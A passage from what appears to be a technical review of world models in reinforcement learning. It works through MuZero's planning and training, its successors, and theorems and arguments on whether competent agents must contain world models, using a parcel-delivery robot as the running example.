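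Here $P(s,a)$ is the probability $f$ assigned to the action, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total number of tries across all actions at that node. $\bar{Q}$ is the action's average value in the search, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The second part of the score is a bonus for actions to which $f$ assigned a high probability but that the search has seldom tried. With Schrittwieser and colleagues' settings, the multiplier $c$ is $1.25 + \log\frac{N(s) + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}$, which stays close to 1.25 in a short search.

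Say the search has run three simulations from the mail room: "go", then "go" followed by "hand over", then "hand over". The average value so far is 18.56 for "go" and 14.4 for "hand over". The highest value in the tree is 23.4, for handing over at the desk. The fourth simulation has three stages:

1. Selection. "Go" scores $0.46 + 0.43$, or about 0.90 before rounding, and "hand over" scores 0.43, so the simulation follows "go". At the next node, "hand over" wins by 1.44 to 0.38. This leads to a latent state where the search has tried nothing, so the scores tie. Suppose it takes "go".
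2. Expansion. One call to $g$ gives a reward of 0 and a new latent state, and one call to $f$ gives that state a value of 23.
3. Backup. The rewards along the path and the final value add up to $0.8 \times 9 + 0.512 \times 23 = 18.98$. The average for "go" rises to 18.70, and the search updates the two later actions on the path in the same way.

The network alone valued the mail room at 18. The search gets closer to the true value of 20 because it replaces part of the network's estimate with rewards from the next few steps. After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each one. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

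### One training segment

MuZero stores the games it plays, including the observed rewards $u$, the proportion of simulations that tried each action, $\pi$, and the search's value estimates, $\nu$. To train, it takes a stored segment, encodes the first observation with $h$ and applies $g$ up to $K$ times, using the actions it actually took. The original experiments used $K = 5$. The loss is

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

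The three terms in brackets measure the errors in reward, value and policy. At $k=0$ there is no reward to predict. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The value target $z$ combines $n$ steps of observed reward with a later search estimate:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}.$$

In Atari, $n$ was 10. In board games the target is the final result, and the loss has no reward term.

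Suppose the robot starts a segment in the mail room and makes two deliveries, with $K = 2$ and $n = 2$. Suppose also that full searches gave values of 19 for the mail room and 24 for the desk. The first target is then $0 + 0.8 \times 9 + 0.64 \times 19 = 19.36$, and the second is $9 + 0 + 0.64 \times 24 = 24.36$.

| Latent state | Reward: predicted, observed | Value: predicted, target | Probability of "go": predicted, search |
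|---|---|---|---|
| code of the first image | none | 18, 19.36 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| after "go" | 0, 0 | 23, 24.36 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| after "hand over" | 9, 9 | 18, 19.36 | 0.6, 0.8 |

With squared errors for value and cross-entropy for the policy, the value terms add up to about 5.5 and the policy terms to 1.6. Training changes all three functions together, so a prediction error two steps ahead also affects how $h$ encodes the first image. As the network improves, its searches improve and supply better targets for the next round of training.

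### What the loss leaves free

In this calculation, $h$ encodes only the first image. The later images affect the targets, because MuZero searched from them during play, but the loss never compares them with a prediction. The model doesn't have to reconstruct any image, so it can drop the pictures on the wall without increasing the loss.

The loss also doesn't compare the predicted latent state after "go" with the code $h$ gives the real image of the desk. The two can be very different lists of numbers, as long as they lead to the right predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

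MuZero's search does not use the rules of a board game after the first imagined move, so it does not check whether later moves are legal or whether the game has ended. The network learns to give a low probability to moves that never occur in its data, and to keep predicting the same value after a game ends.

### The link to proper value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues connect this kind of training to proper value equivalence (PVE) by studying a simplified MuZero. Their version has squared errors and no policy term, and it uses the network's own values in place of the search's estimates. Let $\ell$ be this simplified loss, $\pi$ the policy that generates the data and $d_\pi$ the frequency with which it visits each state. They prove that

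$$C\; \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ell] \ \ge\ \| v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \|_{d_\pi}^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the square of the PVE loss described earlier, with $K$ updates instead of one, averaged over the states that the policy visits.

The average squared error of individual predictions is at least as large as the squared error of the average prediction, so a small loss means that the model's expected rewards and values are nearly right. The term for $k=0$ limits the error in the value function $v$, because a function that barely changes under an $n$-step update in the real environment must be close to $v_\pi$. The term for $k=K$ limits the error in the predicted value $K$ steps ahead. Together, these two value errors and the reward errors limit how far the model's updates can move $v_\pi$. The proof also assumes that the largest error in $v$ is at most a fixed multiple of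 its average error.

The bound is a weak guarantee. With MuZero's Atari settings ($\gamma = 0.997$, $K=5$, $n=10$), the formula for $C$ gives at least about 4,800, so an average loss of 0.01 would allow a typical PVE error of about 7. In a random environment, the loss can't reach zero because individual returns vary whatever the model predicts.

The bound also covers just one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires a model that is PVE for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored some of MuZero's past policies with their value functions and added a loss for each. This slightly improved the median score in runs of 500 million frames on 57 Atari games.

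### Whether the loss picks the right model

A loss is calibrated if minimizing it leads to the model or value function the designer wanted. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss and several related losses are uncalibrated when the model is stochastic, meaning it draws the next state at random.

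The original parcel robot example shows the fault. The robot got through the corridor to the desk, worth 20, with probability 0.75, and otherwise ended up in the mail room, worth 15. Suppose a stochastic model must learn only $q$, the probability of reaching the desk, and the loss is the squared difference between the value of a state drawn from the model and the value of the state the robot really reached. If $q = 0.75$, the two states differ 37.5% of the time, and each mismatch adds $5^2 = 25$, so the average loss is 9.4. If $q = 1$, they differ only 25% of the time and the average loss is 6.3. Minimising the loss therefore produces a model in which the corridor is always clear. That model values the corridor at 16 instead of 15, so a planner would wrongly reject an alternative worth 15.5.

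For any $q$, the average loss is

$$25\,(q - 0.75)^2 + 25\,q(1-q) + 4.69.$$

The first term is the squared error in the expected value, which is what the loss should measure. The last is the randomness of the corridor, which no model can remove. The middle term is the variance of the model's predictions, so minimizing the loss favors models that are too certain. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating this variance from two or more draws and subtracting it. The corrected loss has its minimum at $q = 0.75$.

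MuZero also trains its value function with this loss, and the correction isn't enough to fix that training. Even if the model has the right probabilities, it may draw the desk when the real robot is still in the mail room. For attempts that start in the mail room, the average target is $0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 15 = 18.75$ whichever state the model draws, so the loss pulls the values of both states towards 18.75. *λ-models* (2023) had already argued that MuZero's value learning fails to converge to the expected solution. Voelcker and colleagues recommend the corrected loss for the model and a separate, standard loss for the value function, which compares each state's value with the reward and next state that actually followed it.

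The proofs do not apply to the original MuZero, whose dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues show that MuZero's loss is calibrated for deterministic models, even in random environments. They also prove that, under continuity assumptions, some deterministic model always gives the right expected value one step ahead. In the corridor, such a model can predict a latent state that has a value of 18.75 and corresponds to neither room.

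This averaged state can give the wrong value when the model plans further ahead. A robot that has reached the desk should hand over the parcel, while one still in the mail room should try again. If handing over in the mail room wastes a step and is worth 12, handing over from the averaged state is worth $0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 12 = 18$. That is less than 18.75, because the deterministic model doesn't let the robot choose its action based on where it ended up.

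In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was almost deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also tested simulated humanoid and dog robots. With a stochastic model and a MuZero-style loss, the correction clearly helped on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic, but a deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks.

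### Results and successors

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which had no model. In Go, MuZero searched as effectively as AlphaZero did with the exact rules, even with 10 seconds per move rather than the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations didn't help, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

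It isn't clear how much of MuZero's Atari performance depends on planning during play. MuZero did well with a single simulation, which amounts to following $f$'s policy. *Muesli* (2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with an agent that acts without deep search and learns a model only as an additional training task.

MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare. As with bisimulation codes, an agent that has found no reward can fit its reward and value targets, which are all zero, without learning anything about the game. Reward and value can also provide too little signal when data are scarce. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, where their version of MuZero averaged 56% of the human score after about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games.

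The EfficientZero agent averaged 194%. Its most important addition was a consistency loss, which trains the model to predict a latent state close to the encoding of the actual next image. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at every step, whereas the reward provides only one. Without this loss, the average fell to 88%.

Ye and colleagues then trained a separate decoder to turn latent states back into images. It could recover the current image whether or not the agent had used the consistency loss, but it could recover predicted future images only when the agent had. The consistency loss therefore gave the predicted states information that MuZero's own loss leaves out. Ye and colleagues also report that the consistency loss greatly speeds up training even when data is plentiful.

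EfficientZero also relaxes MuZero's requirement to predict each reward separately, and instead predicts the sum of rewards over several steps. In the video game Pong, for example, it is easy to foresee that a player will miss the ball but hard to name the exact frame in which the point is lost. Without this change, EfficientZero's average fell to 148%.

A consistency loss can conflict with value equivalence. In a random environment, it pulls a deterministic model towards the average of the possible next codes. Voelcker and colleagues point out that the value of this average code equals the expected value only if value is a linear function of the code plus a constant. Their agents still needed the consistency loss to make any real progress on the humanoid tasks.

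In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) built a consistency loss into an agent for robot control. The agent's model has no decoder and learns from its errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward and the value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the lack of a decoder as the difference between TD-MPC2 and the Dreamer agents, which also learn to reconstruct observations. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control.

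TD-MPC2 plans by sampling sequences of actions instead of building a search tree. It uses the model to estimate the total reward from each sequence and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. After several rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again. With one set of training settings, it outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated tasks, and a single agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks.

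Other successors changed the search or the network. A search too short to try every available action can fail to improve the policy. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* addresses this problem with Gumbel MuZero, which samples the first actions without repeats and performs much better with few simulations. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, extended MuZero to environments with random outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues note that this work concentrated on the network's design and did not correct the value loss.

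*UniZero* (2024) argues that MuZero struggles with long-term memory and multiple tasks because it makes too little use of each recorded sequence and its latent states mix the present with the past. UniZero replaces MuZero's model with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and keeps the tree search. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) adapts UniZero to many tasks at once by dividing parts of the transformer into specialized sub-networks. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand the search tree in parallel instead of one state at a time.

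Researchers have begun to analyze MuZero-style learning theoretically in simpler settings. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies it in linear systems with random noise and hidden states, where guarantees can be proved. The paper keeps MuZero's distinguishing features: the agent encodes a stack of recent observations, and it learns the latent dynamics only indirectly, by predicting future costs, values and actions.

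## The case that broad competence requires a model of nearly everything

MuZero only has to maximize its score, so it can ignore anything that doesn't affect that score. But people expect a general-purpose agent to follow instructions that its designers never foresaw, and any feature of its surroundings might matter to any of those instructions. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent able to carry out a wide enough range of instructions must have learned nearly the whole transition kernel. If so, training a policy directly doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning an accurate model, because a policy that capable is at least as hard to learn as the model.

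### The theorem

The environment in the theorem is an MDP without rewards or a discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

The goals are statements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens in what order. In the simplest goals, the agent must bring about one of a set of states, or of state-action pairs, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, and an agent that misses one due at the next step fails the whole sequence. Goals can also include alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its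 longest sequence.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far. On every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time.

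Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who has only the policy can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The same holds for every transition in the environment, so the policy determines an approximation of the whole kernel.

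### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof consists of a procedure for questioning the agent. The parcel robot's corridor leads from the mail room to the desk with probability 0.75. An observer who doesn't know this figure can give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Take the corridor now. Then, in the next ten corridor attempts from the mail room, reach the desk at most $k$ times.
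- Take the lift now. Then, in the next ten corridor attempts from the mail room, reach the desk more than $k$ times.

The opening move doesn't count as one of the ten attempts. It only commits the robot to one of the alternatives. Since the robot can always get back to the mail room, it can make all ten attempts, and nothing it does in between affects how they turn out. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the robot's best move depends only on which alternative is more likely:

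| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.224 | 0.776 | lift |
| 7 | 0.474 | 0.526 | lift |
| 8 | 0.756 | 0.244 | corridor |
| 9 | 0.944 | 0.056 | corridor |

The observer raises $k$ until the robot switches from the lift to the corridor, which happens at $k = 8$. The midpoint between 7 and 8, divided by the ten attempts, gives an estimate of 0.75. The exact match is luck, because ten attempts give estimates only in steps of 0.1.

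A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the worse alternative if it is at least 90% as likely as the better one. At $k = 7$ the probabilities are 0.474 and 0.526, a ratio of just over 90%, so this robot might switch one step early, which would make the estimate 0.65. At every other value of $k$ the ratio is below 90%, so the robot must choose the better alternative.

In general, $N$ attempts require a goal depth of $n = 2N + 1$, with one sub-goal for the opening move and two for each attempt. The failure rate limits how far the switching point $k^*$ can be from the median number of successes, because both the chance of at most $k^*$ successes and the chance of at least $k^*$ must be no lower than $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. A binomial distribution has little probability far from its mean $NP$. A standard inequality then gives

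$$\left|\frac{k^*}{N} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}},$$

and putting $N = (n-1)/2$ into this formula gives the theorem. To recover the whole kernel, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

### How accurate the model has to be

With a failure rate of 0.1 and a transition probability of 0.5, the bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Depth can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 1,001, its policy still determines the transition probability to within 0.071.

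For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Suppose the lift jams once in a hundred rides. Depth 101 allows for 50 rides, and the chance of no jams in those rides is 0.605. An optimal robot will therefore bet on no jams, just as it would if the lift never jammed, and the observer will record the probability as zero. The robot's bet doesn't change until the goal covers 69 rides, at depth 139. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the true probability takes a depth of about 22,000, compared with about 220 for a probability of 0.5.

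Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that sometimes fail, or that are competent only at goals of limited depth, may leave rare transitions unlearned. How rare these have to be depends on the goals. Suppose the robot must bet on either a jam on the next lift ride or four failed corridor attempts in a row, which have a probability of only 0.004. It should bet on the jam if the probability of a jam is 0.01, and on the corridor failures if the lift never jams. A robot that is competent at every goal of depth 9 has to choose correctly in both cases, so the formula describes a limit on what one method of questioning can extract and may understate what the agent must know.

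At depth 1 the bound is infinite, and Richens and colleagues prove that a better method wouldn't help. If every goal concerns only the next state, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely, so it needs no model of the transition probabilities. For example, if the corridor and the lift have the same chance of reaching the desk, always taking the corridor is optimal whether that chance is 0.01 or 0.99.

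### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which asks about unbroken runs of successes or failures instead of totals. Their environment was randomly generated, with 20 states and 5 actions, and each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and questioned them about goals of different depths. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

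| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the better-trained agents. The average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth that an agent could handle with low average regret, the same rate as in the theorem.

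The experiment didn't test whether a capable model-free agent would give equally good results. Every agent learned a model from its training data and planned with it, although the procedure used only the resulting policy. The errors that remain at great depth probably come from the agents' models, not the procedure. In 10,000 random steps, an agent sees each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations leaves a typical error of about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to recover an agent's model faithfully.

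### Changes in the environment

An agent can be broadly competent by achieving many different goals or by pursuing a single goal under many different conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps its regret low across a large set of distributional shifts, which are changes in how the environment produces what the agent encounters. They prove that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which others. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. Earlier work had already shown that a causal model is sufficient for adapting to such shifts.

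*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition by working backwards from the agent's utility. The parcel robot's success depends on whether the corridor is clear, which depends on where the cleaners are, which depends on their schedule. If the robot still does well whenever somebody changes one of these links, it must know how each variable affects the next. By the same reasoning, it must know the causal structure of everything that affects its utility. The pictures on the walls don't affect its utility, so the theorem doesn't require the robot to model them.

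The causal theorem requires more in another respect. Suppose a warning lamp and a blockage always appear in the corridor at the same step. The transition kernel gives the probability that both will appear, which is enough for planning, but a robot can't tell from it whether the blockage turns on the lamp or the lamp causes the blockage. The robot needs to know this to cope after somebody disconnects the lamp. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

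Nayebi proves that even a perfect transition kernel does not in general determine counterfactuals, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, the corridor and the lift might each work half the time. In one building they always fail together, and in another exactly one fails each time. The transition probabilities are the same in both buildings, but a robot that has just failed in the corridor would have succeeded by lift only in the second.

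### Agents that randomize or cannot see the state

The original theorem covers only agents that never randomize and always see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, but with a tradeoff.

For agents that randomize, the failure rate must be below one half. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between two alternatives will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, whatever the transition probabilities are, so an observer learns nothing about those probabilities from its choices. If the failure rate is below one half, the observer can look for the point where the robot starts to favour the other alternative. The resulting bound is looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.075 for a failure rate of 0.1, a transition probability of 0.5 and a depth of 101.

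The theorem also holds if the agent can't see the state, even in a world where every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the true states. After its opening bet, the agent can wander at random. It has no deadline, so it will eventually make all the required attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. It only has to get the opening bet right, and for that it needs to know the transition probability.

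Cifuentes recognizes that this is a strange notion of competence. If the goals referred to observations instead of states, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The result depends heavily on which goals the agent must achieve, and it doesn't show that an agent with poor sensors must work out the hidden dynamics to do well by its own standards.

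Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. In the original procedure, "at most eight successes in ten attempts" covers 1,013 different sequences of successes and failures. The new goals have only two alternatives, each a single sequence. An observer could ask the parcel robot to choose between one failure in the corridor and a run of successes. One failure has a chance of 0.25, four successes in a row have a chance of 0.316 and five have a chance of 0.237. An optimal robot chooses the run of four but not the run of five. From these two choices, the observer can work out that the probability of success in the corridor is between 0.72 and 0.76. These goals have a depth of at most 11. At that depth, the original formula gives only a bound of about 0.19 for an optimal agent.

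### Average regret and memory

No real agent is likely to meet a guarantee that holds for every goal. Nayebi instead assumes that average regret is low, with regret on each goal measured as a fraction of the best achievable chance of success.

The argument treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better alternative has a chance of $\tfrac{1}{2} + m$ and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$, its regret is

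$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

When the better alternative has a chance of 0.75, the regret is two-thirds of $w$. So if an agent's average regret is 0.01 on bets at least this clear, it makes the wrong bet on at most 1.5% of them. Close bets reveal little, but with many attempts only a small share of the thresholds produce them. If each goal covers 500 attempts and the average regret over all transitions and thresholds is 0.01, Nayebi's formula limits the average error in the recovered probabilities to about 0.09, apart from a small rounding term.

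Greater depth reduces only part of this error. An agent could know nothing about one transition in a hundred and still have an average regret of 0.01, because its regret on any goal is at most 1. Under the worst-case theorem, however, enough depth reveals every transition. A guarantee on average regret is more realistic, but it allows the agent's model to lack some transitions entirely.

When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi's agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to certain observations. From these bets alone, the observer can learn only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. Suppose the corridor is either clear or blocked all day, and the robot has no sensor reports. A robot that thinks it is clear with probability 0.6 will make the same bets as one that puts the probability at 0.9. The observer can tell the two apart by offering a choice between the bet and a lottery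 with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With ten lotteries for each prediction and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error in the recovered predictions is at most 0.15.

Nayebi's proof that memory can be necessary also relies on such bets. In the earlier example with four overnight sensor reports, the probability that the corridor is blocked is 0.941 after three "blocked" reports followed by a "clear" one, and 0.059 after one "blocked" report followed by three "clear" ones. Both series end with "clear", so a robot that remembers only the latest report must bet the same way after both. However it bets, its average regret over the two cases is at least 0.47. Any robot with a lower regret must remember something that distinguishes them. Unlike Cifuentes's result, Nayebi's concerns bets that depend on what the agent observes, and it applies to the agent's memory, not just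 to its policy.

### How much the goals assume

The obvious objection is that the theorem recovers a broad model from the agent because it assumes broad goals. In the building with ten pictures, the goals can refer to any of the 2,048 states. The observer may ask the robot to make sure that a particular picture goes from straight to crooked at most eight times in ten. A robot that does well on every such goal has to know about the pictures, but a robot that delivers parcels never faces such a goal. Nayebi accepts this, writing that "necessity is task-relative" and that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

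Richens and colleagues reply that the proof doesn't use all the goals. To recover one transition probability from $N$ attempts, the observer needs only about $N$ composite goals, and Cifuentes's version also needs a number proportional to $N$. This addresses the doubt that an agent could be competent at every goal of depth 101, since the number of such goals is astronomically large. It doesn't address the objection about the pictures, because the observer needs a separate set of goals for each transition. The building with ten pictures has 6.3 million entries in its kernel, so the full set of goals is still enormous, and most of them concern pictures. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the premise that general agents don't perform equally well on all goals, and so certifies the model one transition at a time.

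The case is stronger for agents built to follow instructions. Their designers can't list the goals in advance, and a user might well ask for a picture to be straightened. Researchers have already built agents that accept new goals in linear temporal logic without further training, which is the setting of the theorem. Richens and colleagues also think it likely that many other sets of simple tasks would work as well as theirs. If ordinary training tasks include such a set, an agent that learns them will have learned enough to plan for tasks it has never seen, which could explain why some abilities appear in large models without specific training. They haven't identified such a set of natural tasks and leave the search to future work.

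Another assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents. A robot that breaks when it falls down the stairs can't attempt the fall fifty times, so the procedure cannot measure how likely the fall is. Irreversible transitions like this one are among those a designer would most want the robot to know about.

Finally, the theorem is about what an observer can extract from the policy, so it leaves open whether the agent itself has or uses a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also allows that a policy can contain a model implicitly, but adds that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment, even for an agent meant for many tasks.

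## The case that competence requires no model

The extraction theorem concerns agents that can be given a vast range of goals. Many competent machines perform only one task, and for them the view that a good policy needs no model is much harder to dismiss.

### Brooks's robots and the policy as a table

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described a series of mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several activities in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, with no central system in charge. Brooks rejected dividing an intelligent system into units that pass representations of the world to one another. A parcel robot of this kind might have one activity that turns it away from anything close by and another that follows the wall, neither of which needs a map.

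Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. When somebody moves a chair, a stored map goes out of date, but a robot that looks before each step can detect the chair's new position.

The theory of MDPs supports him for any single task. If there are finitely many states and actions and the agent can see the state, some optimal policy is a table that lists one action for each state. The parcel robot's table has two rows: in the mail room, take the corridor; at the desk, hand over the parcel. A robot with this table always acts optimally, even if it got the table from another robot and has never tried the lift. The table contains no probabilities, values or predictions. It can also be very short when many states share a best action, as in the coarsest merging rule. In the building with ten pictures, the same two rows cover all 2,048 states.

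Anyone who claims that competence requires a model has to explain why this table isn't a counterexample. Richens and colleagues do so by requiring competence at many goals. One could instead define a model so loosely that the table has one, but that makes the claim trivial.

### Two degenerate models

A degenerate model gives the right action or value for one task but contains no correct information about what follows from actions. Two are easy to build for the parcel robot, which reaches the desk with probability 0.75 by the corridor and 0.25 by the lift.

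In the standstill model, every action leaves the robot where it is. The action listed in the robot's table earns 1, and any other action earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.8, following the table is worth $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ in either state, and trying the lift once lowers this to 4. A planner that uses this model therefore takes the corridor, which is optimal. But for any deterministic policy, however bad, we can build a model in the same way that makes a planner follow it. If the table listed the lift, the model would reward the lift and the planner would choose it.

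In the payout model, each action immediately gives a reward equal to its optimal long-run value, and the episode ends. The reward is 15 for taking the corridor, 13 for taking the lift and 20 for handing over the parcel, so the planner only has to pick the action with the largest reward. Q-learning converges to these same values in this building. Anyone could therefore redescribe a model-free robot that has learned them as a planner with a payout model.

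| Policy and starting state | True value | Standstill model | Payout model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always corridor, mail room | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Always corridor, desk | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Always lift, mail room | 6.67 | 0 | 13 |
| Always lift, desk | 13.33 | 5 | 20 |

The payout model gives the corridor policy its true value in both states, so it is properly value equivalent (PVE) for that policy. In this building, it is not PVE for any other policy. Its payments are based on the robot acting optimally after its next action, so it overvalues any policy that would make further mistakes. Suppose the corridor closes for good and, while the robot is in the mail room, somebody offers it 10 to give up the job. The robot should accept, because the job is now worth only 6.67. If it used the payout model, it would refuse, because the lift's value in that model is still 13.

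Both models also fail when the goal changes. Suppose the robot now has to watch the mail room and earns 1 for each step that starts there. It should choose the lift, which more often leaves it there. But a planner using either model with the new rewards will rate the corridor and the lift equally, because each model predicts the same result for both.

Adjusting the old rewards doesn't work either. If each corridor attempt carries a penalty of 2.5, always taking the corridor is still better than always taking the lift, by 7.19 to 6.67. But subtracting this penalty lowers the corridor's reward to 12.5 in the payout model, below the lift's 13, and to −1.5 in the standstill model, below the lift's 0, so both planners would wrongly switch to the lift.

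The claim that competence requires a model is therefore more than a redescription of the policy only if the model also has to be right about something else, such as where actions lead, what other policies are worth or which actions suit other goals. Requiring the model to be PVE for every deterministic policy rules out both degenerate models but still allows the earlier model of a robot that never reaches its goal. Requiring the model to match the transition kernel rules out that one too. The claim also needs a way of finding the model that doesn't assume the answer, because anyone can write down the standstill model by copying the table, or the payout model by first solving the problem.

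### How much one optimal policy reveals

The table contains no predictions, but it depends on the building. If the lift were the better route, an optimal robot would need a different table. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much an observer learns about an environment from its optimal policy.

The environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions in each. The observer knows the reward, which depends only on the state and is not the same in every state, but starts out considering every transition kernel equally likely. The policy is deterministic, has no memory and can see the full state. Harwood and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the environment $X$ and its optimal policy $\Pi$, meaning the average number of bits that one reveals about the other, is exactly

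$$I(X;\Pi) = n \log_2 m.$$

The result holds whether the agent maximizes discounted reward over an unlimited future, total reward over a fixed number of steps, or average reward in the long run. If there is only one step, the result also requires every state to be a possible starting state.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the corridor's transition probabilities with the lift's turns any environment where the corridor policy is optimal into one where the lift policy is optimal. A similar swap connects any two policies, so each of the $m^n$ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties have probability zero, so each share is $1/m^n$. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to a fraction $1/m^n$, which takes $\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$ bits.

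The parcel robot has a choice only in the mail room, so an observer can learn only one bit from its policy, that the corridor works more often than the lift. If the observer started with uniform beliefs about both probabilities, their average estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for the corridor and falls from 1/2 to 1/3 for the lift. The observer cannot learn from the policy that the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

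A full transition kernel for $n$ states and $m$ actions has $nm(n-1)$ free numbers. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, that is 1,900 numbers. Storing each one to two decimal places takes about 7 bits, or 13,300 bits in total, nearly 300 times the roughly 46 bits that the optimal policy for one reward provides. Doubling the number of states doubles the information in the policy but roughly quadruples the size of the kernel.

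Writing down an arbitrary table of $n$ actions also takes $n\log_2 m$ bits, so under these assumptions everything in the table is information about the environment. Harwood and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimality requires, but they make no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

The exact figure depends on the observer's initial beliefs. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any initial beliefs that stay the same when the actions are relabelled. But an observer who already gave the corridor a 0.9 probability of being the better route would learn only 0.47 bits on average. The uniform prior also treats the best action in each state as independent of the others, whereas in a building where the pictures affect nothing, the same action is best in 1,024 mail-room states. A realistic agent could therefore need much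 less than $n\log_2 m$ bits.

Harwood and colleagues chose a single reward partly because they find the goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem unnatural. Their theorem covers only optimal policies, and they leave to future work agents that are nearly optimal, that randomize, or that have memory.

### A rock that models the waves

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle define "model" too loosely. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics have cited them as evidence that good control requires a model. For example, a paper of advice for new robotics students cites both as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

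Under the internal model principle, a controller counts as a model if, while regulation is perfect, it runs by itself and has a different state for each state of the exosystem.

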